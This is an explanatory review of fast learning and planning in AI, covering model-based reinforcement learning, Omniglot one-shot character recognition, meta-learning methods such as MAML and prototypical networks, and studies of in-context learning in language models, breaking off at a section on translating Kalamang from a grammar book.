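# Fast Learning and Planning in AI Systems: What Few-Shot and Model-Based Methods Have and Have Not Achieved

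## What counts as learning a task quickly, and what planning is

In artificial intelligence research, fast learning means getting good at a task from little experience of it. Researchers call this sample efficiency and measure it by how many examples, actions or hours of play a learner needs to reach a given level. The usual standard is how quickly people learn. A person can often play an unfamiliar video game passably after a few minutes, and can pick out a new written symbol after seeing it once. The neural networks that made the field famous in the 2010s typically needed thousands of examples or hundreds of hours of play.

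Two lines of research address that gap. Few-shot learning means learning a task from a handful of examples, or from a single example in the one-shot case. In model-based learning, a system learns how its surroundings respond to its actions and uses that knowledge to plan. Systems often combine the two, but neither requires the other. A program can learn to recognise a symbol from one example without choosing any actions, and a program that plans its chess moves very well may have needed millions of practice games.

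### One maze, two learners

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a reward signal. Researchers describe a task by its states, the actions available, a transition rule and the rewards. The transition rule, written p(s′|s,a), gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. In a maze, the states are the squares, the actions are moves, the walls determine the transition rule, and the reward is the food at the end. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The learner tries to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible, with later reward usually counting for a little less.

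*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard definitions of model-free and model-based learning. A model-free algorithm learns directly which actions lead to reward, without building a model of what they cause. A model-based algorithm learns which states and rewards follow from each action, and it plans by working out the consequences of actions before taking any.

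The difference shows up when the reward moves. Take a T-shaped maze in which each arm is two steps long and the food lies at the end of the left arm. A common model-free method, Q-learning, keeps one number Q(s,a) for every state and action, an estimate of the reward to come. After each move it shifts that number towards what just happened:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + β [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, the "max" term is the highest estimated value among the actions in the next state, γ discounts later reward, and β sets how far each experience moves the estimate. Let γ be 0.9 and β be 0.5. After long training, the last step in the left arm is worth 1, turning left at the junction is worth 0.9, and everything on the right is worth 0.

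Now the food moves to the end of the right arm, and both learners run once down each arm. That is enough for the model-based learner. Its map of the maze still holds, two entries in its table of rewards have changed, and recomputing gives 0.9 for turning right and 0 for turning left. It turns right on the next run. The model-free learner goes through this instead:

| Runs down each arm since the food moved | Value of turning left | Value of turning right |
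|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.62 |

The first pair of runs changes only the value of the last step in each arm, and the effect reaches the junction one visit later. A larger β would speed this up, but the values would still move back only one step per run, so a longer maze would take more runs. The table also makes learning look faster than it would otherwise be, because it has the learner try both arms equally. If the learner chose by its own estimates, it would keep turning left and would find the food only on an occasional random detour.

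Psychologists knew the same contrast from animals. In 1930 Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik gave three groups of rats one run a day in a maze, an experiment that Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook figure, summarises. One group found food at the end from the first day and another group never did. A third group found none until day 11, and on day 12 those rats did as well as the rats that had been getting food all along. A purely model-free learner would have had nothing to learn from during the days without food. Tolman's explanation was that the rats had formed a cognitive map of the maze and used it once there was a reason to. (The inference isn't airtight, since getting out of a maze may be a small reward in itself.)

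Lake and colleagues extend the point to people playing Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by hopping across moving ice floes. They suggest that a competent player could switch at once to getting the lowest possible score, or to dying as fast as possible. These new goals change the game's reward but not its transition rule. Lake and colleagues don't test whether players can do this, but they find it hard to see how anyone could without a model.

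### Dyna, or practice inside a learned model

In the T-maze, the learner already had a model. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture, from 1990, learns the model and the policy together. After each real step, the system updates its policy from the result and records what the action led to. Before the next real step, it takes k simulated steps. In each one, it picks a state and an action, looks up what the model predicts, and applies the same learning rule as if the step had really happened.

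In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested planning on a 6-by-9 maze with a reward only at the goal. He compared 0 (plain trial and error), 10 and 100 simulated steps per real step, averaging over 100 runs each. With 100 simulated steps, the system had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. Planning sped up learning because, without it, each trip adds only one step to the learned route. Halfway through the second trip, the system without planning had learned only the last step, while the system with planning had spread the value of the goal back across much of the maze.

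Sutton's systems did less well when their models became wrong. In another test, he let them learn a short path for 1,000 steps, then blocked it and opened a longer one. This is harder than moving the food because the transition rule has changed, so the learned model is no longer correct. With k = 10, the versions of Dyna built on Q-learning needed about 800 steps to find the other path, and an earlier version of Dyna hardly recovered. When Sutton instead opened a shortcut and left the old route intact, only the version with a bonus for actions it had not tried for a long time found the shortcut. The others kept using the old route, which still worked. A learner can therefore replan at once only if its model is still correct. Otherwise it first needs real experience to find out what changed.

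A world model is a learned predictor of what follows from an action. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, note that researchers in model-based reinforcement learning use the term narrowly, for a learned transition function together with a reward predictor, while others apply it to general-purpose simulators of many kinds. The narrow sense is more useful for comparing learners because it makes clear what the model has to predict correctly. A rollout is a sequence of steps simulated with the model. A system can use rollouts when it makes a decision, by comparing a few possible futures and taking the first step of the best one, or beforehand as practice, as Dyna does. After enough practice, it can act without looking ahead.

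In the simplest Dyna, as *Dyna-H* (2011) describes it, the model is a table that returns the last observed result of each action, so a simulated step is close to replaying past experience. That may explain a result in *The Effect of Planning Shape on Dyna-style Planning in High-dimensional State Spaces* (2018), where the experimenters applied Dyna to several Atari games. Even with a perfect model, single simulated steps gave surprisingly little benefit over running more updates on the experience already collected. Fewer and longer rollouts made a large difference. The experimenters hypothesize that a model is useful when it produces experience that the system has not already had.

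### What a learner has before it starts

Unlike the maze learners, which began with nothing, most modern systems are pretrained, meaning that they are trained on large amounts of general data before they are given the task in question. Training a neural network adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, which normally stay fixed once the network is in use. A pretrained network can adapt to a new task in two ways. Further training can adjust its weights, or the weights can stay fixed while examples placed in its input change what it computes next. When a system gets better at the task in the second way, researchers call it in-context learning.

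Meta-learning trains a system on many tasks so that it can learn a new one of the same kind quickly, a goal that pretraining need not have. An inner loop learns a single task. It starts from weights θ and applies a learning procedure U to a small set of examples D, producing a learner φ = U(θ, D) adapted to that task. An outer loop tests φ on further examples of the same task and changes θ so that, averaged over many tasks, the system has lower error after seeing only a few examples.

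With mazes, the outer loop might run through thousands of layouts with the food in a different place each time, while the inner loop is a few runs in one layout. A system trained this way could learn to search a new maze systematically and return straight to the food once it has found it. The inner loop may change the weights, or it may use a memory while the weights stay fixed. Networks with a fast memory store were already doing the latter in 2016, and this resembles in-context learning because both adapt to a task without changing weights. The benefit is expected only for tasks of the same kind, so training on mazes gives no particular reason to expect quick learning of chess.

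### Three quantities that "fast" can refer to

A system can count as a fast learner because it needs little experience within the task, little experience before the task, or little computation. Reducing one of these usually increases another, so a claim of fast learning is incomplete unless all three are reported.

Sample efficiency measures how much experience within a task a system needs to learn it. In games, researchers often fix the amount of play and compare scores on a human-normalised scale, 100 × (system − random) / (human − random), where random play scores 0% and a reference human player scores 100%. If random play earns 100 points and the human earns 1,100, a system that earns 600 scores 50%. When the goal is to finish the task, researchers may instead measure action efficiency, which compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need.

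A system's experience before a task includes pretraining and whatever its designers built in by hand. A harness, the software that controls a model's inputs, memory and tools, can supply a good deal of human knowledge about a task the system has never encountered. People also have prior experience, and how to weigh it against a system's is disputed.

Computation is the easiest to overlook, because the time a system spends acting in the task doesn't reflect it. In the 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Andrew Moore compared Q-learning with Dyna on a maze problem. Q-learning took 531,000 steps of experience to reach an optimal policy, while Dyna took 62,000 but did about six times as much computing. The extra computing is worthwhile if each step means moving a robot, but not if steps take negligible time and effort. Systems can also do more computing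 when they are used. A reasoning model, which is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, does more computing per answer without any more experience of the task.

### Why people learn fast: an argument of 2017 and the replies

People clearly need little of the first of these quantities. In a 2017 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Lake and colleagues set out to explain how people manage with so little.

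Their main claim is that people learn by building causal models, which represent the process that produced what they see. A person who sees a new letter learns roughly how someone would draw it, and can therefore recognise other copies, write new ones and identify their parts. People build such models quickly because they compose them from parts they already have. For example, they can understand an unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle as a new arrangement of wheels, a platform, a post and handlebars. People have also learned how to learn, a phrase that goes back to the psychologist Harry Harlow in 1949. One example of a letter doesn't show how much that letter varies between writers, so a person who generalises correctly from it must have learned about that variation from other letters.

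Fast learning and planning build on what Lake and colleagues call start-up software, the understanding of objects and of other people's goals that infants show early. It matters even for the Atari game Frostbite, where someone who watches an expert steer away from the birds can infer that they are dangerous without losing a life to one.

"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" proposed two challenges. In the Characters Challenge, a machine sees one example of a new handwritten character and must, as people can, recognise it, produce new versions, break it into parts, and invent further characters in the same style. In the Frostbite Challenge, a machine must learn the video game Frostbite about as fast as people do and cope with changed goals. The model-free network of the time had trained on the game for hundreds of hours, compared with two hours for the human tester, and still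 played it badly.

There is good evidence that people learn such things quickly. The claim that they use causal models to do so in Frostbite is an inference from their speed and flexibility, and Lake and colleagues introduce it with "We speculate".

Lake and colleagues accept the objection that people and the network weren't doing the same task, since people come to Frostbite with years of experience and the network came with none. Their point is that people never start from scratch, and the question is what form their prior knowledge takes. They decline to say how much of it is innate and how much is learned.

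*Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), a reply to Lake and colleagues by nineteen researchers at DeepMind, accepts that humanlike intelligence needs rich internal models but argues that machines should learn those models themselves. Lake's program for characters had pen strokes built in, which worked because its designers could guess the right structure. Botvinick and colleagues question whether anyone could do the same for Japanese cuisine or ice skating. To the complaint that neural networks needed heavy pretraining to do well on characters, they answer that the hand-built program also depended on pretraining, because its designers drew on what they had already learned. They see meta-learning as a way to give machines prior knowledge without building it in by hand, and they accept built-in structure if it is generic, such as the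 assumption that an object is the same object wherever it appears in an image. They also warn against writing off model-free learning, which was already coming to need less data.

Lake and colleagues report hearing a bolder reply in discussions with their peers, that enough data, rich enough tasks and enough computing power would produce the missing ingredients without anyone designing them. They sympathised but doubted it. They argued that evolution found the brain's structure by trying different structures over millions of years, whereas training a network only adjusts weights inside a structure that researchers have fixed in advance, and that this might fail however much data there is.

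This doubt is the most vulnerable part of their case. A large pretrained network that learned new games in minutes and switched goals on request would prove them wrong about what ordinary training can achieve. Their account of fast learning would still stand if the network contained causal models, because they leave open where the ingredients come from.

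## Omniglot: recognising a handwritten character from one example

Handwritten characters were already a test case in the dispute over built-in and learned structure. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, presented a data set called Omniglot and a program that learned its characters about as well as people did. Omniglot contains 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, some in use, such as Korean, and others invented, such as the alien script in the TV series *Futurama*. Twenty people drew each character on a screen, and the data set records the path of the pen as well as the finished image.

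In the main test, called 20-way one-shot classification, the learner sees one image of an unfamiliar character and has to find the same character among 20 from that alphabet, all in another person's handwriting. Random guessing has a 95% error rate. "One-shot" describes only the test itself, since a program may first train on a background set of about 19,000 drawings of 964 characters from 30 other alphabets.

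### A character as a small program

Lake and colleagues' method, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), represents a character as a short procedure for drawing it, stroke by stroke. A stroke lasts from when the pen touches the page until it lifts, and is made of simpler movements from a library of 1,250 that BPL extracted from the background drawings. A relation specifies whether each stroke begins at the start of an earlier stroke, at its end, somewhere along it, or independently of the others. For example, a capital T could be a horizontal stroke and a vertical one that begins partway along it.

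BPL scores a possible explanation of an image by multiplying three probabilities:

P(procedure) × P(drawing | procedure) × P(image | drawing)

The first is high for procedures that combine common movements in common ways. The second covers how much hand movements vary between drawings of the same character, and the third covers how ink becomes pixels. BPL estimates most of these quantities from the background set.

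To learn a new character, BPL works backwards from the image to the procedure that produced it. It thins the image to a skeleton one pixel wide, proposes many ways a pen could have traced it, and keeps the few with the highest scores. For the 20-way test, it refits those procedures to each candidate image, calculates log P(candidate image | first image), and chooses the candidate with the highest value. In one of the paper's examples, the matching image scored −646, while two other characters scored −1,276 and −1,794.

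BPL had an error rate of 3.3%, compared with 4.5% for the 40 human participants. This doesn't show that BPL is better than people, because the participants answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate. The error rate was 13.5% for a standard image-recognition network and 8.0% for a Siamese network, which learns to judge whether two images show the same thing. The Siamese network's training data included altered copies of the original images.

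Lake and colleagues also tested BPL with parts of it removed. Its error rate rose to 14.0% when they allowed only one stroke per character, and to 11.0% when they disrupted what it had learned about variation between drawings. They then cut the background set to five alphabets, which is closer to what most people know. BPL's error rate was still only about 4%, compared with 22% to 24% for the standard network. This is strong evidence that BPL's structure reduces the amount of experience it needs, though the comparison isn't quite even because BPL trained on pen movements as well as images, while the networks had only the images.

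Recognition was one of five tasks. In another, judges saw nine human drawings of a new character next to nine by BPL, and had to say which set came from the machine. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and only 3 of 48 judges did reliably better than chance. Judges were right 49% of the time when BPL generated new characters in the style of an unfamiliar alphabet, and 51% when it generated them with no constraints. BPL did a little worse at parsing a character into strokes, where judges who watched films of the drawings being made identified the machine 59% of the time. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that BPL captures less of a character's structure than people do. It doesn't represent symmetry, parallel lines, or the fact that the bar across a 7 is optional.

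### Prototypical networks

Two influential meta-learning methods appeared in 2017, and neither has pens or strokes built in. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, train a network f to turn each image into a point, so that drawings of the same character land close together. On Omniglot, each point has 64 coordinates. The prototype of character k is the mean of the points for its n examples:

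c_k = (1/n) Σ f(x_i)

For a new image x, the method measures the squared distance d from f(x) to every prototype. A formula called the softmax turns these distances into probabilities:

p(k | x) = exp(−d(f(x), c_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(f(x), c_j))

Suppose points have only two coordinates, there are three characters with two examples each, and a new drawing is mapped to (1, 2).

| Character | Example points | Prototype | Squared distance | exp(−distance) | Probability |
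|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1), (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.368 | 72% |
| B | (1, 3), (3, 3) | (2, 3) | 2 | 0.135 | 27% |
| C | (3, 0), (3, 2) | (3, 1) | 5 | 0.007 | 1% |

The method classifies the drawing as an A. During training, the loss is −log of the probability given to the correct character, which would be 0.33 here if the drawing is an A and 1.33 if it is a B. If it is a B, training would adjust the weights of f to move drawings like this one closer to B's prototype and further from A's. Snell and colleagues organise the training into episodes, which are practice tests with 60 randomly chosen background characters each. At test time, the weights stay fixed, so learning a new character only means averaging the points of its examples, or using the point itself if there is just one.

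### MAML

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, let the weights change instead. Their method, MAML, looks for starting weights θ from which a step or two of ordinary training is enough to learn a new task. The inner step is

θ′ᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

where Lᵢ is the error on a few examples of task i, the gradient ∇Lᵢ(θ) is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and α is the step size. The outer update then changes the starting weights:

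θ ← θ − β∇_θ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ)

Here Lᵢ is the error on further examples of the same task, and β is a second step size. The outer update uses the gradient of the error after the inner step with respect to the weights before that step. MAML therefore adjusts the starting weights according to how changing them would affect the result of learning.

An example with one weight, θ, and two tasks shows why this matters. Let the errors be L₁ = θ²/2 and L₂ = 9(θ − 10)²/2, and let the step size α be 0.1. The best value of θ is 0 for the first task and 10 for the second. One inner step covers only 10% of the distance to the best value in the first task but 90% in the second, because the second error is much steeper.

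| Starting weight | Total error before the inner step | Total error after it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (best without an inner step) | 45 | 32.85 |
| 1 (best for MAML) | 365 | 4.05 |

MAML uses a starting point that is very poor for the second task because one gradient step will correct most of the error. The method works for any model trained by gradient descent, including agents that learn from reward.

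### An easier test and the original one

On the usual 20-way one-shot test for meta-learning, prototypical networks had an error rate of 4.0% and MAML 4.2%. These rates look similar to the human one, but people had taken a different test. In *The Omniglot challenge*, a 2019 report on three years of progress, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum pointed out that most meta-learning researchers had adopted a version from 2016 in which the 20 characters come from different alphabets and are easier to tell apart. This version also had a larger background set, which researchers enlarged fourfold by counting rotated characters as new ones. To make the comparison fair, Lake and colleagues retrained a prototypical network for the original test.

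| Learner | Errors, original test | Errors, original test with 5 background alphabets | Errors, easier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | at most 4.5% | – | – |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% | – |
| Standard network | 13.5% | 23.2% | – |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% | 4.0% |
| MAML | – | – | 4.2% |

On the original test, the prototypical network did no better than the standard network, which had never practised one-shot tasks. With five background alphabets it did worse. Lake and colleagues were judging rivals to their own program, but bias can't easily explain why the same method's error rate rose from 4.0% to 13.7%.

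More training data could close the gap. One network that repeatedly compares two images reached a 1.5% error rate on characters from the same alphabet after training with randomly distorted images and extra characters made by rotating existing ones. Lake and colleagues have little objection to the distorted images, which arguably stand in for what human vision already handles. They object more to the thousands of extra characters, since most people learn to read and write only one or a few alphabets.

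The other tasks had received much less attention. Some networks could draw new examples of a character, but often with too much or too little variation, and nobody had asked judges to evaluate those drawings. Networks had little success at inventing characters for a given alphabet, and no new system had attempted all five tasks.

The gap in the table dates from 2019 and shouldn't be read as current. Researchers did keep using easier tests, though. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) notes that most published research still compared characters across alphabets. In *OmniPrint*, Sun, Tu and Guyon (2022) offered a harder replacement for Omniglot because recent methods were almost perfect on it. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026) cites a 2022 accuracy of 98.7% for 20-way one-shot classification. *Where to Bind Matters*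 (2026) pools all 50 alphabets and splits them by character, so a network can train on some letters of an alphabet and be tested on others.

### What the networks had learned to do

MAML's design suggests that its networks become good at changing quickly. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu, Raghu and colleagues, 2019) tested whether they do, or whether the outer loop has already produced features (the measurements a network takes of an image) that work for any new task, leaving the inner loop with little to change.

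Researchers trained networks with MAML and then let the inner loop change only the last layer. On miniImageNet, a harder test that uses photographs, accuracy with five categories and one example of each fell from 46.9% to 46.3%. The last layer has to change in any case, because it assigns the output labels, which mean different things in each task. The earlier layers computed almost the same thing before and after the inner loop, even when it was free to change them.

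Raghu and colleagues then simplified the method. One variant, ANIL, updates only the last layer in the inner loop, during both training and testing. Another, NIL, takes a network trained with ANIL, removes the last layer at test time and compares the new image's features directly with those of the examples. On 20-way one-shot Omniglot, MAML scored 93.7%, ANIL 96.2% and NIL 96.7%. At test time, NIL does almost the same thing as a prototypical network, although the two methods look very different.

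"Learning to learn" therefore overstates what the networks did on these tests. They had mostly learned in advance which differences between images matter, and only had to apply that to a new task. Practising on few-shot tasks still helped. In a direct comparison by Raghu and colleagues on the one-shot miniImageNet test, features from MAML training scored 48.4% and features from ordinary classification training scored 39.7%.

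Reusing features isn't a defect in itself, since BPL also learns its library of movements beforehand and reuses it, much as people reuse their experience of other letters. But BPL can use its movements to draw and invent characters, which isn't possible with features trained only to tell characters apart.

The finding may also depend on the tests, in which new tasks closely resemble the training tasks, so old features are likely to fit. *Meta-ticket* (2022) describes a variant of MAML called BOIL, which freezes the last layer and so forces the features to change. BOIL did better than MAML and ANIL when the new tasks came from a different domain. Relying on old features may therefore be a handicap on less familiar tasks.

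### Matching people, and disputes over the match

The best-known later claim that meta-learning matches people comes from Lake and Baroni (2023), *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They gave 25 people 14 example instructions in an invented language, each paired with a row of coloured circles. Some words stood for a colour, and others for an operation such as repeating a colour three times. Participants then had to carry out 10 new instructions, including some that applied an operation to a word they had only seen on its own.

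Lake and Baroni trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on a long series of such tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar. The network learned each new task from the examples in its input. People gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4%. On answers longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%.

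Some of this agreement was by design. Lake and Baroni also wanted to model human errors, so they trained the network on a mixture of correct answers and typical human mistakes, with mistakes about as frequent as they were in people. Stronger evidence of the network's ability is that its best run got everything right when it gave its most probable answers instead of random samples. Lake and Baroni say they set out to model adults' skills, and they make no claim about how adults acquire them.

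Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) dispute that the network generalises as people do in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. They found that it struggled with rules even slightly outside the range of its training and behaved inconsistently on many problems inside that range. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) also reports failures to combine known parts reliably. Lake and Baroni reported that their best run could infer some rules absent from its training, so the network isn't confined to rules it was trained on. But the participants, unlike the network, had no training on thousands of similar invented languages, and matching them on one set of questions is weak evidence that the network would match them on others.

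There appears to be no published test of a current general-purpose vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) on Omniglot's original 20-way test or its drawing tasks. The nearest work is *Classifying the Unknown* (Simon, Mocaer and colleagues, 2025), which presents Rosetta, a specialised system built to classify symbols from unfamiliar scripts using examples in its input. A fair test of a general model would need new characters, because Omniglot's alphabets come from a public website and a model pretrained on much of the web may have seen them already.

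## GPT-3 and after: learning a task from examples in the prompt

Researchers trained prototypical networks and MAML on thousands of small tasks set up for that purpose. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, could learn from examples without such training. It is a language model, a network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and it had 175 billion weights, about ten times as many as any earlier comparable model. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it on more than two dozen sets of language tasks without changing any of its weights.

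"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, presented each task in three ways. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one solved example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit in the model's context window, usually 10 to 100. The usual method at the time was fine-tuning, or further training on the task, which typically takes thousands of examples or more.

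In one task, the model has to remove random symbols from between the letters of a word. A prompt for it might look like this, with the first line taken from Brown and colleagues:

```
s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n = succession
g/a r!d.e!n/e r = gardener
m.o/u!n t/a.i!n =
```

The model continues the text, and its answer is correct if it writes "mountain". In the few-shot test of the three word puzzles below, the prompt contained 100 examples.

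| Task | Instruction only | One example | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove inserted symbols | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Restore a word with its letters shifted round ("lyinevitab") | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Restore a word spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Add two four-digit numbers | 4.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Find the word pair with the same relationship (five choices) | 53.7% | 59.1% | 65.2% |

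Model size mattered a great deal. With examples in the prompt, the full GPT-3 model got every two-digit addition right, while the next largest, with 13 billion weights, got about half right. Larger models also tended to gain more from the examples, with a wider gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores. But even with examples, no model could reverse a word, and GPT-3 did poorly on some reading tests and on ANLI, which tests whether a model can judge if one statement follows from another.

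These scores are out of date, since current models can add four-digit numbers from an instruction alone. But it is still an open question whether the model learns new tasks from the prompt or recognises patterns from its training. Brown and colleagues argued that GPT-3 did seem to learn the word puzzles from the prompt, because it could rarely solve them without examples and such artificial puzzles are unlikely to occur in its training text. In a footnote, though, they left the question open. A less exciting explanation is that GPT-3 could already strip symbols out of a word but didn't understand the instruction until it saw an example. The jump from 8% to 45% after one example fits that explanation rather well.

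### Induction heads

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each of its attention heads scores how well earlier positions in the text match the current one and copies information to it, mainly from the best matches.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described how two such heads can continue a pattern that occurs only in the prompt. In the made-up sequence "blick dax wug blick", a head in an early layer copies the identity of each token to the next position.

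| Position | Token | Information from the early head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | blick | none |
| 2 | dax | comes after "blick" |
| 3 | wug | comes after "dax" |
| 4 | blick | comes after "wug" |

The induction head sits in a later layer. At position 4, where the token is "blick", it finds the earlier position marked as coming after "blick", which is position 2. It copies the token there, "dax", and raises its probability as the next token. If the model then outputs "dax", the same steps lead to "wug". In general, after A B … A, the next token is probably B. This rule works even for words that were not in the training data, because it depends only on where they appear in the prompt.

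Olsson and colleagues made the broader claim that induction heads account for much of in-context learning in general, including in large models. Some of the evidence is that induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same time, as *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) recounts. That alone can't show that one causes the other. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more direct test, in which researchers switched off every induction head in three language models while the models were learning artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

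This is good evidence for small models on pattern-continuation tasks. But literal copying can't solve the symbol puzzle, because "mountain" doesn't appear earlier in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues hypothesize more broadly that some heads look for earlier tokens with a similar meaning or role, not just identical ones, and predict the kind of thing that followed the earlier match.

*In-Context Algebra* (2025) tests how much of learning from a prompt is copying. The experimenters trained transformers on algebra problems in which the symbols changed meaning from one prompt to the next, so the networks had to work out each symbol's meaning from the prompt. The networks learned to copy answers they had seen, including reusing the answer to a·b for b·a where the order makes no difference. They also learned to recognise the element that leaves others unchanged, and to rule out answers by keeping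 track of which symbols belonged together. Copying was therefore only part of what these networks did, although they were small and trained only on algebra.

### Choosing among known tasks, or running a learning rule

Theorists have tried to describe the whole process without tracing individual heads. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), proposed that a model treats the examples as evidence about which task it is facing. Training text contains many kinds of task, and predicting the next word well means working out which one is under way. In formal terms:

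P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, question) × P(task | examples)

The sum runs over the tasks the model has learned. Suppose it has learned three rules for numbers and, before any examples, assigns a probability of 60% to "add 3", 30% to "double" and 10% to "square". Suppose also that text that follows a rule gives the right answer 90% of the time and any particular wrong answer 1%.

| Examples in the prompt | Add 3 | Double | Square |
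|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 3 → 6 | 66.6% | 33.3% | 0.1% |
| 3 → 6, 5 → 10 | 2.2% | 97.8% | under 0.1% |

Two examples are enough, because the model only has to choose between rules it already has. Xie and colleagues tested the idea by training small networks on artificial text that mixed several hidden "concepts", and the networks learned from examples in their input. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved that a model can pick up a task efficiently from a prompt if its pretraining text is a mixture of such tasks. They conclude that in this setting the model mostly identifies the task and learns little new.

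The proof assumes that the task is in the mixture. The model in the table cannot learn the rule "multiply by 7 and subtract 2" from any number of examples, because that rule is not in its mixture. What real models can do therefore depends on the range of tasks they have learned and how flexibly they combine them, and nobody has a list of the tasks in a large model's pretraining data. How often each task appears in that data also matters. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2025) finds that heavy-tailed training data, in which unusual tasks turn up relatively often, helps a model select the right task when conditions change but makes it generalise worse, especially from little data.

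Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues took a different approach in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022). They showed that attention can carry out a step of training inside the network's ordinary computation. Let the examples be pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ) that follow a rule y = w·x, with w unknown. Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with step size η, gives

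w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ

and the prediction for a new input x is therefore

w·x = η Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

A simplified attention head computes a sum of this form. It multiplies the new input x by each earlier input xᵢ, then adds up the answers yᵢ, weighted by these products. With the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, a step size of 0.2 and the new input 3, the two terms are 0.2 × 2 × 3 = 1.2 and 0.2 × 4 × 6 = 4.8. They add up to 6, which is double the input. This is equivalent to one training step on w, without changing the network's own weights. Further layers can perform further steps. The process is close to MAML's inner loop, except that nobody programmed it.

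When von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers with simplified attention on such problems, the networks behaved much as the formula predicts. This shows what attention can do, but language models use a more complicated form of attention and train on text, so they may not work the same way. The account is in doubt even for regression. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites experiments in which transformers trained to fit lines from examples failed when prompts came from a different distribution, which shouldn't happen if they were running the fitting procedure. Their behaviour looked more like memorisation of the training distribution.

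The two accounts could both be true, since a network could use something like gradient steps to reach an approximately Bayesian answer. The Bayesian account better explains why pretraining data matters so much. It also implies that if the examples only help to identify a task, errors in them should often do little harm, which researchers can test on large models.

### What happens when the labels are wrong

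In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues tested whether the examples in a prompt need correct labels. In a prompt for classifying film reviews, for instance, each example pairs a review with the label "positive" or "negative". They replaced the correct labels with random ones in prompts for twelve models, including GPT-3. Accuracy dropped only a little, and most of the benefit of having examples remained. The examples were still useful because they showed the format, the possible labels and the kind of text to expect.

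A model that scores well after reading random labels must have learned what a positive review is before reading the prompt. This doesn't mean that models never learn from labels, because these tasks relied on a distinction the models had already learned. *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports a different result for a small transformer when the labels had no meaning outside the prompt. Shuffling them cut its accuracy from 78.3% to 49.6%, which is chance.

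In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues flipped every label in the prompt, so that positive reviews were marked "negative" and negative ones "positive". A model that follows the prompt should then give the wrong answer every time. Small models mostly ignored the flip and used the words' usual meanings. The largest models followed it often enough that their accuracy, scored against the true labels, fell well below chance. They were also better than small models at using labels with no relevant meaning, such as "foo" and "bar". Consistent errors in the prompt can therefore override what a large model learned before, so Min's finding doesn't extend to every larger model and every kind of wrong label.

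Still, the models in Wei's experiment had learned something small. They could already tell good reviews from bad ones and only had to attach new labels to them. Even in simpler cases, models don't always follow the prompt. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) gives a model a sentence saying that a person with an invented name lives in an invented town, then asks where that person lives. The base model answers with the town in the prompt. A version fine-tuned on invented names and towns sometimes answers with a different town, apparently because what it had stored in its weights influenced the answer more than the prompt did.

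### Kalamang, from one grammar book

A stronger test needs material that wasn't in the model's training data. Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with fewer than 200 speakers, has almost no presence on the web. Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues gave language models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, and asked them to translate (*A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, 2023). *Cartridges* (2025), which reuses the test, has one selection from the book of about 50,000 tokens and another of about 100,000, along with 375 sentence pairs.

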